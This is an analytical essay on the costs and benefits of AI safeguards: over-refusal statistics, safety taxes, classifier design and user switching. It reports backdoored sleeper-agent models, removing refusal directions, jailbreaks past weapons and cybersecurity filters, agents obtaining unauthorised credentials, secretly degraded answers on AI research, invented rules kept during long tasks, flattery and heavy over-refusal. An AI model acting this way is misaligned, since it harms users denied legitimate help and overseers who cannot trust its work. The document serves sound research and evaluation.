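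He also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, with a system that learns on the job like an eager 15-year-old. SSI's approach then differs from OpenAI's in how capable the first released system is. The first mistakes the public sees would come from a very strong system rather than from weak ones, as they do under OpenAI's approach.

SSI's stated plan has not changed much since. SSI and NVIDIA's July press release, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), still called it a "straight-shot" company with one product. In late August, after hints from investors, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first model might be close. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described the company by its goal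 and funding.

Patel's argument for release is that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. The comparison works well for wrong drug doses but less well for catastrophic harm, because people can investigate a plane crash and make other planes safer, while a catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. SSI's secrecy has a different weakness, because if SSI found a way to make powerful systems safe and told nobody, the discovery would protect only the company's own users, and it has long had none.

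### What researchers can learn without users

Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, requires access to the model's parameters but doesn't require the model to have users. In 2024, researchers examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single direction in its internal activity. When they removed that direction, the model stopped refusing harmful requests. Chen and colleagues have since reported that their agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to this direction to make models harder to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests).

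Researchers can also build a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. No company could learn this from its users, because nobody knows which hidden flaws a commercial product has. The method's weakness is that a flaw researchers put in may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by itself.

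Comparing training methods doesn't require users either, as the two studies with automated researchers show. Testers can also search for some rare faults before release. One technique on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* looks for categories of question that reliably make a model act out of character. The search can only find faults that its designers know how to recognise, so it does little to catch harms that appear after months of use.

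### Whether today's lessons will last

People who worry most about superintelligence may doubt that safety results from today's models matter. Today's models are weak enough that developers can catch most of the mistakes they make. A much more capable system might behave well in every test because it can predict what the testers want, and a fix for flattery in a chatbot might not prevent that.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related objection to having AI systems do the research. Even if those systems aren't trying to sabotage anything, their work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer would then build the next system wrongly believing it was safe. This risk is greatest where success is hard to measure. The ten faults in the August study all had benchmarks, so its success gives little reassurance about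 faults without benchmarks.

But a researcher who avoids today's systems can make such errors too, because she has to rely on her own judgment about machines that don't exist. Someone who expected the April method to work on Claude Sonnet 4 found out whether it did by trying it. An untested theory of superintelligence may contain mistakes just as serious, and its author will learn of them only when someone builds the system.

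The objection does weaken the case for studying popular products in particular. If the aim is to make future systems safe, lessons from more capable systems are more useful, and the most capable systems are often unreleased. Researchers can test whether a fix carries over by developing it on one generation of models and applying it unchanged to the next. Each success would be slight evidence that the fix will work on the following generation too, but even several in a row wouldn't show that it works on a system able to deceive its testers.

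## What safeguards cost, and whether research can lower the cost

A fix that works on a popular product protects nobody if the developer drops it because it is too expensive. Developers copied preference training because it needed little computing and made their assistants better. Many safeguards have neither advantage, so whether developers keep them depends on how large the safety tax is and how much of it they will accept.

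### Four kinds of tax

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, distinguishes three ways an AI system competes with others. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later. A safeguard can make a system less competitive in each of these ways. Retraining may make a model worse at mathematics, a filter requires extra computing for every answer, and six months of testing may let a rival launch first.

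Which loss matters most depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines a world where one AI project suddenly improves so fast that the first to do so controls the future. A rival system that is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, would lose. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually over decades, a delay of 100 days hardly matters, but running costs do, because the cheapest and most capable designs will spread. In a long struggle between a few powerful factions, each would want the most capable AI advisers and care little about their price.

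Over-refusal is a fourth kind of tax. It lowers performance, but ordinary performance tests can miss it because it affects some users badly and others not at all. For example, a model that refuses to help a virologist can still have the best mathematics scores.

### The safety–usefulness curve

Shlegeris's essay for Redwood Research puts these losses on one graph, with usefulness on one axis and safety on the other. Each set of safeguards is a point, and a curve joins the points where no other set gives more safety for the same usefulness. Research moves the curve outward, so the same loss of usefulness gives more safety. Pressure moves a developer along the curve, towards more safety and less usefulness.

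Suppose a developer can choose among three safeguards whose effects simply add up.

| Safeguard | Accidents prevented in a year | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests | 40 | 2% |
| Monitoring of agents | 30 | 3% |
| Longer testing before release | 50 | 10% |

A developer that will accept a 5% loss adopts the filter and the monitoring and prevents 70 accidents. If research cuts the loss from longer testing to 3%, the developer will choose testing over monitoring and prevent 90. Cutting it only to 6% changes nothing, because the developer still won't accept that loss. Cutting the loss from monitoring to 1% makes the product more useful but prevents no more accidents. If employees persuaded the developer to accept a 15% loss, it would adopt all three safeguards and prevent 120.

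Shlegeris describes two situations where developers choose roughly in this way. In one, a well-meaning developer shares the safety researcher's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, because a competitor is perhaps a year behind and the developer thinks it would be a disaster if the competitor caught up. Oddly, making such a developer more capable can make it safer, because a longer lead lets it do more to make its AI safe. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weaker than it sounds, since advances reach rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

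In the other situation, limited political will, the developer cares less about the risk but lets its safety staff choose the safeguards within a budget it sets. The staff can also enlarge that budget by finding evidence that convinces the developer the risk is real.

The model fails when a company is trying to satisfy somebody else's idea of safety. A law that capped each company's yearly risk of an AI takeover would in theory restore efficient choices. Shlegeris doubts that anyone will pass a useful one, because he expects companies to impose a risk of roughly 10% or 20% a year, and a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than set a cap. He therefore favours safeguards that outsiders can check and that still work when the company installing them isn't very sincere.

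### A weapons filter that became much cheaper

Anthropic's filters against weapons requests show how far research can lower the cost of safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote plain-language rules about what to allow and forbid, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off partway.

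In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate on real traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement says the rise in refusals, equivalent to 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, wasn't statistically significant.

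A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a two-stage successor. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while answering. It checks every conversation and adds almost no computation. If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a larger classifier checks the request and the answer together. The team compared four designs.

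| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new design saves a lot of computing. If the older design added 23.7% and the new one adds 3.5% of that, the new one adds about 0.8%, which fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Refusals fell by about a third in Cunningham and colleagues' own side-by-side comparison. Their headline comparison, 0.05% against 0.38% in 2025, implies a larger improvement, but those two numbers come from different measurements.

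The evidence that the new system is harder to break is also weak. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. But even if the protection is only as good as before, Anthropic now provides it with a thirtieth of the computing.

### Who gets refused

A filter can have a low average refusal rate and still refuse a large share of one small group's requests. If one request in 1,000 comes from a biologist, and the filter refuses half of those and nobody else's, its average refusal rate is 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

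Refusals were concentrated in this way in tests of later Claude models, whose safeguards cover more than the weapons filter did. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) includes a test in which models diagnose rare diseases. Three other models ranked the right disease first in 21% to 28% of cases, but Fable 5 did so in only 0.36%, because its safeguards blocked nearly every question. According to Anthropic's documentation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would handle blocked requests, but the API named Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 refusals across the benchmarks.

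Over-refusal can also obstruct safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) asks models to screen genetic designs for danger, which is a defensive task. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 of 100 harmless designs, and Opus 4.8 refused 18. Both refused even more of the designs that stood in for toxins, where screening is most needed.

Some of this loss seems avoidable. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offers models a choice between a sure reward and a gamble. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% when the sure reward was listed first. Opus 5 had refused none of the study's questions. Refusals that depend on the order of two options protect nobody, so removing them would not reduce safety.

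Developers can also reduce over-refusal between versions. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate text environments, and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards blocked many of its questions. The refusal rate fell from 80% for Fable 5 to 41% for Fable 5.1, and from 64% for Opus 5 to 41% for Opus 5.5. On the questions they answered, the two Opus versions scored almost the same, about 44% and 45%. If refusals count as wrong answers, the overall Opus score rose from about 16% to about 26%, almost entirely because Opus 5.5 refused less.

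A lower refusal rate is an improvement only if the model still refuses dangerous requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on both harmless and dangerous requests, using 47 sets of three prompts. Each set poses the same protein-design task about a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as the one that causes tuberculosis, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated germ. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6, which had the highest rate, must have refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts, since they make up a third of the total.

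The team measures judgment by subtracting each model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the most dangerous ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, though six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus. It refused more harmless prompts and was no better at catching dangerous ones.

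The score is flawed because even the most dangerous prompts describe legitimate research, so a model gains points for refusing to help a scientist neutralise a toxin. Weidener and colleagues therefore also wrote 15 prompts with plainly harmful aims. Three models, including Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, refused only once in 75 attempts, so their low refusal rates elsewhere don't show good judgment.

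Refusals do more damage when an agent works through many steps, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If a model wrongly refuses 1% of steps and any refusal ends the job, a 40-step job will finish only about 67% of the time.

### Losses in reasoning

Safety training can also make a model less capable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions. One version was trained on immediate refusals with a short, fixed line of thought, and the other, called SafeChain, on answers with long chains of reasoning.

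| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on immediate refusals made the model very safe but erased everything it had gained from reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this procedure. However, the procedure was crude because they trained on safety examples alone, without mixing in mathematics or science to preserve what the model had learned.

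Researchers soon found safety training methods that weaken reasoning less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while training the rest for safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that such methods reduced the loss to a slight one.

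By November 2026, the average loss in reasoning had almost disappeared in one set of experiments. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning together. At each step, the safety examples push the parameters in one direction, s, and the reasoning examples push them in another, r. If the two conflict, meaning that their product s·r is negative, the method removes the part of s that works against r:

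Corrected s = s − (s·r / |r|²) × r

For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−3, 4), the corrected push is (0, 4). The model still learns most of the safety lesson, and to a first approximation the lesson no longer harms its reasoning.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, average safety scores rose from 44% to 93%, while average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. On models of two other sizes, the average for these subjects rose slightly. These changes are about as small as the tests can detect, since one of the five tests has only 30 questions and a single answer on it moves the average by 0.7 points. The correction step explains only part of why the losses were so small. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 2.5 points lower in mathematics and one point lower in coding, still far smaller losses than Huang and colleagues found.

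But part of the tax now took the form of refusing harmless requests. The original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless requests in these tests. The safer model refused 47.7%, or 22.3% after Sun and colleagues trained it specifically to answer such requests. Anyone who looked only at reasoning scores would conclude that the tax was gone. The tests use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be lower.

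### Reserving expensive checks for dangerous actions

Developers can also reduce the tax by applying an expensive safeguard only where it matters. Suppose an AI agent's ordinary action costs one unit of computing, and a very thorough check costs 100 units. Checking every action would make the system about 100 times as expensive. Checking one action in 1,000 adds only a tenth of a unit per action:

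0.001 × 100 = 0.1, or 10%

A developer that reserved safeguards for high-stakes actions could afford ones that seem too expensive for general use, such as having several models review a plan or handing the action to a slower, heavily tested agent. A bank might readily accept a 10% increase in total cost to protect its largest transfers, even if it wouldn't pay 100 times as much for every email.

This approach depends on an initial screen recognising the dangerous 0.1% of actions. If the screen misses a fifth of them, even a perfect second check won't catch that fifth. To miss fewer, the screen has to flag more harmless actions, which quickly increases the overhead. Anthropic's probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, roughly 100 times as much as the system finally refuses. At 100 units per check, this would add 550% overhead instead of 10%. Anthropic's total overhead is only about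 1%, which implies that each second check uses less than a fifth of the computing that went into the answer.

Attackers also try to make their requests look ordinary. Testers got past Anthropic's older filters by scattering fragments of a forbidden question through computer code. And a developer may be wrong about where the danger is. Before the July breach, OpenAI believed its security tests were isolated from the outside world, so it could easily have counted them among the 99.9% of work that needed no special check.

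A more reliable approach is to sort actions by the permissions they require. Companies already let only a few employees move money and make everyone else send a request. A developer could likewise let only a heavily checked agent access its most sensitive systems. Nobody would then have to guess whether an action is dangerous from how it looks, but this works only if other agents can't get around the access controls. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials that nobody had given them.

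### Whether reliability pays for itself

Optimists argue that the tax can be zero or negative, because customers want AI systems that do what they are told. Their best example is preference training, which began as safety research and improved the product. OpenAI's abandoned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra also supports their argument, since a method that kept the model within its assigned scope would have given the company a product to sell.

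The argument is weakest for faults that harm people other than the customer. A filter against weapons requests improves answers for almost no customers, so the best research can do for such safeguards is bring their cost close to zero.

Monitoring of agents is a harder case, because it protects strangers but also saves the developer from expensive accidents. With a fixed supply of computers, OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring would reduce the company's output by about a sixth, the equivalent of losing 61 days a year. Counting only lost time, monitoring would have to prevent five or six stoppages a year like September's 11-day stoppage to make up for that loss. Including lawsuits, lost customers and postponed launches could easily make monitoring worthwhile, and so could reducing its overhead. At an overhead of 3%, preventing one such stoppage a year would be enough.

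### Advice that attackers can read too

Some of the cost of safeguards may remain no matter how smart models become. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe asking Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, which it refused to give. They then wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to make them unhappy and wanted to be prepared. This time it listed tactics, which a bully could also use.

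They model the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker with exactly opposite interests, to find out whether a cleverer answer could help only the victim. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors each night and a burglar can try one. The table shows the guard's losses.

| | Burglar tries north | Burglar tries south |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches north | 0 | 1 |
| Guard watches south | 3 | 0 |

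The guard's best plan is to watch the north door on three nights out of four, chosen at random, which limits her average loss to 0.75. If an AI publishes this plan, the burglar can solve a pair of equations to find his own best plan, which is to try the north door one night in four.

Anyone could solve this small game unaided, but Mattsson and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in games too hard for the players to solve alone. Three conditions can't all hold:

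1. The AI's advice always lets the defender work out her best plan.
2. In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to work out his.
3. Both players can read the advice, and the AI can't tell which of them is asking.

The proof assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender and can solve systems of linear equations. It also assumes that the defender has no secret key that the attacker lacks. The result matters only if there are games the attacker couldn't solve without help. For the games in the main theorem, this depends on an unproven but widely believed conjecture that dividing some problems among many processors can't greatly speed them up.

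The burglar's new knowledge endangers only guards who never read the advice. A guard who follows the published plan loses 0.75 a night on average whichever door he tries, so she is no worse off than the plan promised. Similarly, when a company publishes a software flaw along with the repair, those who install the repair are safe and everyone else is more exposed.

The theorem also covers only advice that is always as helpful as possible, and less complete advice may do better. Another of the team's games has four equally likely situations. Knowing the true one helps the defender in two of them and the attacker in the other two. The defender wins half the time if the AI gives no advice or tells both players everything, and three-quarters of the time if it reveals the situation only when this helps her. An AI that withholds some facts can therefore help defenders more than one that tells everyone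 everything, provided it knows which facts help whom.

A developer can also give up the third condition by finding out who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic initially released some frontier models only to organisations they had approved. An AI could ask follow-up questions that a real victim could easily answer, though a patient attacker could learn to imitate a victim. Checking identities by hand is practical for a few hundred security firms but not for a billion users. On popular products, research into cheap, private ways to verify users may therefore reduce over-refusal in biology and cybersecurity more than a better filter would.

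### Where a lower tax changes the outcome

The value of making a safeguard cheaper is the harm the safeguard prevents multiplied by the increase in the chance that a developer uses it. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 10,000 injuries a year on a very popular assistant, and the developer will certainly keep using it even if its cost doesn't fall. Making it cheaper would save the developer money but prevent no additional injuries. The same safeguard would prevent 1,000 injuries a year on a rival assistant with a tenth of the users. If research lowers the cost and so raises the chance that the rival's developer adopts the safeguard from 20% to 80%, the research prevents 600 injuries a year in expectation.

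So the number of users alone is a poor guide to which safeguard to make cheaper. If Anthropic would have kept its weapons filter even at an added cost of 23.7%, the cheaper version could have made Claude safer only through how Anthropic used the savings. The same method could lead a developer with less money to adopt a filter it had ruled out. It wouldn't help with an open-weight model, because users can leave the filter out.

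Research on popular products offers the largest gains when their developers are close to dropping a safeguard. A developer is likely to consider dropping a filter that blocks most of a hospital's harmless questions, because the hospital will press for its removal. A researcher who reduced these wrongful refusals without increasing the number of dangerous requests that get through could preserve the filter's protection for everyone. She would do more good by working on another problem if the developer would keep the safeguard anyway, or if the safeguard's critics are satisfied with one that doesn't work.

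## Whether stricter safeguards drive users to less safe products

A safeguard can lose much of its benefit if users who dislike it switch to other products. The fourth premise of the argument for directing safety research to widely used systems is that the harm then moves with these users and may grow. Whether it grows depends on how much harm the safeguard prevents, how many people leave, and how dangerous the alternative is.

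### The break-even point

Count the harm to an average user before the safeguard as 1. The safeguard removes a fraction e of that harm for everyone who stays. A fraction d of users leave for another product, which does k times as much harm per user as the original did before the safeguard. The total harm per original user is then:

Total harm = (1 − d)(1 − e) + d × k

The first term is the harm to those who stay, and the second is the harm to those who leave. The safeguard does good overall only if the total is below 1. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in d turns this into d × (k − 1 + e) < e. If k is greater than 1 − e, both sides can be divided by the bracket:

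d < e / (k − 1 + e)

If k is at most 1 − e, the alternative is at least as safe as the guarded product, so total harm falls no matter how many people leave.

Suppose a safeguard removes 30% of a product's harm, but the users it drives away switch to an alternative three times as harmful as the original product. The safeguard then reduces total harm only if fewer than 13% of users leave (0.3 / 2.3). If the product has a million users and harmed 1,000 of them a year before the safeguard, losing 10% of users would result in 630 people harmed among those who stayed and 300 among those who left, a total of 930. Losing 20% would bring the total to 1,160, which is more than before the safeguard.

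A safeguard that removes only 5% of the harm increases total harm if more than 2.4% of users (0.05 / 2.05), or about one in 41, leave for a less safe product.

| Harm per user of the alternative (k) | Most users who can leave if the safeguard removes 30% of harm | Most users who can leave if it removes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | No limit | No limit |
| 1.5 | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 13% | 2.4% |
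| 7 | 4.8% | 0.8% |

If the rival product is no more harmful than the original was before the safeguard, the safeguard can't raise total harm, even if every user switches. The risk is greatest when a safeguard irritates many people but prevents little harm, and the alternative is much more harmful.

### Who leaves, and what they do next

The formula assumes that everyone who leaves moves to the other product, but some people will stop using chatbots. If half of the leavers stop, the average harm to leavers falls from 3 to 1.5, and the limit for the stronger safeguard rises from 13% to 37.5%.

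The users most at risk may leave first, which is more worrying. Someone who wants a chatbot to agree that his neighbours are spying on him has more reason to leave when it stops agreeing than someone who uses it for spreadsheets. Suppose 5% of users leave, but they accounted for 30% of the harm. With e at 30% and k at 3, harm to those who stay is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the original total, and harm to those who leave is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Total harm rises by 39%, even though the share of users who left is well below the 13% break-even point. The d in the formula should therefore be the share of harm that leaves, which a developer can't work out from its subscriber numbers.

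Many people use several assistants and may take only the refused request to another one, which is less dangerous than switching entirely. Suppose the refused requests used to cause a fraction e of the harm, users take a share x of them elsewhere, and the other product's answers are j times as harmful. Total harm is then 1 − e + e × x × j times what it was before, so it rises only if x × j is greater than 1. If users take half their refused requests elsewhere, the safeguard increases harm only if the other product's answers are more than twice as harmful.

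The formula also leaves out lost benefits. If a person gives up on asking a chatbot about her symptoms, the formula counts that as a success because a chatbot she doesn't use can't harm her, even though she may have needed the answer.

This approach also doesn't work for catastrophic harm, which doesn't add up user by user. If a filter on weapons requests drives away 40% of a product's biologists, the risk of an engineered pandemic may not change at all. That risk depends on whether anyone who wants to build a weapon can get equally good help from a model without the filter. If no such model exists, the filter protects everyone, including people who have left the product. The filter may achieve little when such a model is available, even if nobody leaves.

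### How people react to a refusal

Outsiders can't see how many customers a safeguard drives away, but they can see what people do right after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this from the logs of 15 language models. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt one time and answer it another. Kireyev used this variation to compare near-identical risky prompts that received different responses, and checked whether the user sent another message.

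The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and log collection. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no detectable effect. The matching matters a great deal because people who send risky prompts are more likely to stop whatever the model does. For one model, Koala-13b, a simple comparison suggested that refusals lowered the chance of continuing by 21 points, but the adjusted estimate was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

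The effect of a refusal also depends on who is using the model. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o lowered continuation by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky prompts. Some users try again. In one collection of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

These figures aren't estimates of d, because users who abandon a conversation may return within an hour, and others may carry on but cancel at the end of the month. The logs also come from research platforms whose users include many enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products.

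Users showed a stronger dislike of refusals on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 pairs of answers, separating refusals on ethical grounds from those caused by a lack of ability or information. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, against a usual rate of 36%, according to Kireyev's summary. But choosing the other answer on the screen takes no effort, whereas leaving a product means learning a new one and perhaps losing past conversations.

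*User preferences for large language model refusals*, a paper from the London School of Economics, uses votes from the same site to model how refusals affect market shares. It finds that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones but give better answers and keep larger shares. Users may therefore tolerate refusals from a model that is otherwise better, which would let the developers of the best models be stricter than a struggling competitor could be.

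The wording of a refusal also matters. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the model had made up. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Average satisfaction was still slightly lower than among participants who saw no refusals, but refusals didn't lower people's opinion of the other answers.

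A user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), found that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to partial compliance, in which a model helps with part of a request. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in whether people thought it had acted ethically, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. A developer may therefore be able to keep more users by explaining refusals and helping with the safe parts of requests, without giving out anything more dangerous.

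### Claude Fable 5's filters

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. If a filter flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. The filters also covered distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. In its launch post, Anthropic said the switch to the older model happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the filters would catch harmless requests. The day after the launch, they flagged a journalist's question, "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

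Filters that interrupt 5% of sessions can affect far more than 5% of users. If each session independently had a 5% chance of triggering a filter, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one interruption a month. In practice fewer users would be affected, because people who work in the filtered subjects would get most of the interruptions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. People in other fields got the model sooner, but biologists had to use the older one.

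### The hidden limits

Users objected much more strongly to another Anthropic safeguard, which limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. The model still answered, but less well than it could, and in this case Anthropic did not tell the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect only about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers complained that they could no longer trust their own tests of the model. Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" because of its secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepted that the visible filters, though frustrating, were consistent with Anthropic's stated views.

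Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. In a statement to Wired that Futurism quoted, it said requests about frontier model development would now go openly to Opus 4.8 and apologised for making "the wrong trade-off".

The episode caused trouble for the company again in November, when some developers accused Claude of deliberately spoiling long machine-learning projects. One, the startup founder Pietro Schirano, built a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work from being sent to Claude, according to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*. Edwin Arbus, who handles communication with Anthropic's users, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything but acknowledged the hidden limits of June. He blamed much of the problem on "excess caution". During a long task, Claude may invent rules and keep following them after they have stopped being useful. Infobae reported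 that Anthropic had seen this in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work as well as in Fable.

The evidence of sabotage was weak. Some of it was Claude's admissions when users challenged it, and Drew Breunig, another startup founder, pointed out that chatbots apologise even when they have done nothing wrong. But he also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI. Fable 5.2 does have limits on its AI research ability, which keep it close to Opus 5.5 in that field. Anthropic says it has disclosed these limits.

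Anyone who predicted this reaction from the number of requests a safeguard affects would have badly underestimated it. Once people know that a developer has secretly weakened some answers, they have reason to suspect every poor answer, including ordinary mistakes. Secret weakening can therefore make even people who were never affected look for another product, whereas a visible refusal annoys the person who receives it.

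### The revision of the filters

Fable 5's cybersecurity filters became stricter before they became more precise. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

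Other models could provide at least some of what the new filter blocked. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws. All eight models it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working exploit. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. But if its tests are right, someone who took these requests to a competitor would get much the same help, so blocking them made almost nobody safer. This conclusion doesn't extend to the harder attacks that Anthropic's filters are mainly meant to stop.

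Anthropic then loosened the filters in several steps.

- **August:** A rewritten biology filter sent about 85% fewer requests to the fallback model, by then Opus 5, in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results mostly got through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.
- **September:** Fable 5.1 had 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says this was partly because the company now allowed the model to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them.
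- **Fable 5.2:** Anthropic's early trials showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Le Goff, a technology journalist.

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be multiplied together. The September figure combines better accuracy with a change of policy, since requests the company has decided to allow no longer count as alarms, false or otherwise. Anthropic doesn't say how many dangerous requests the looser biology filter misses, only that it verified that the filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The revisions very probably lowered d in the formula, but outsiders can't tell how they affected e.

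Customers had been pressing for the changes. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Such customers can switch especially easily because they already have access to several models.

Data retention was a problem as well as refusals. Anthropic kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to detect misuse, and later admitted that this made the model hard for many companies to adopt, especially in regulated industries, according to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. Statistics on refusals would not count a hospital that turned Fable 5 down over this rule. Anthropic responded with a system that keeps the data in storage the customer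 controls.

Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) describes one customer's reasoning. Claude refused to help the writer with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history, then wrote it when given the same prompts in a new conversation. The writer was considering Gemini, which seemed better value and more consistent, but was still using Claude because its answers were better. One person's account can't show how common this is, but it fits the finding that quality can outweigh refusals. If the writer did switch, it would be to another large company's product with safeguards, where k may be close to 1.

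### GPT-4o and the safeguards users resist

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. Many users liked this fault, but OpenAI quickly withdrew the update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also reinforced people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

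Users' ratings had helped produce this behaviour. OpenAI had given more weight in training to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company launched the update despite its testers' doubts because it had done well in live trials. OpenAI reversed it after so many people complained publicly.

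People can evidently enjoy a flattering reply and still dislike an assistant that flatters them all the time, so short trials are an unreliable guide to whether a safeguard drives users to other products. If a developer had tested a safeguard against flattery in April 2025 by counting approving clicks, it would have concluded that the safeguard drove users away, when in fact the flattery caused the outcry.

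Later events showed that some users were deeply attached to the model even without that update. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model to paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own count, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Those users still numbered in the hundreds of thousands, and they objected again.

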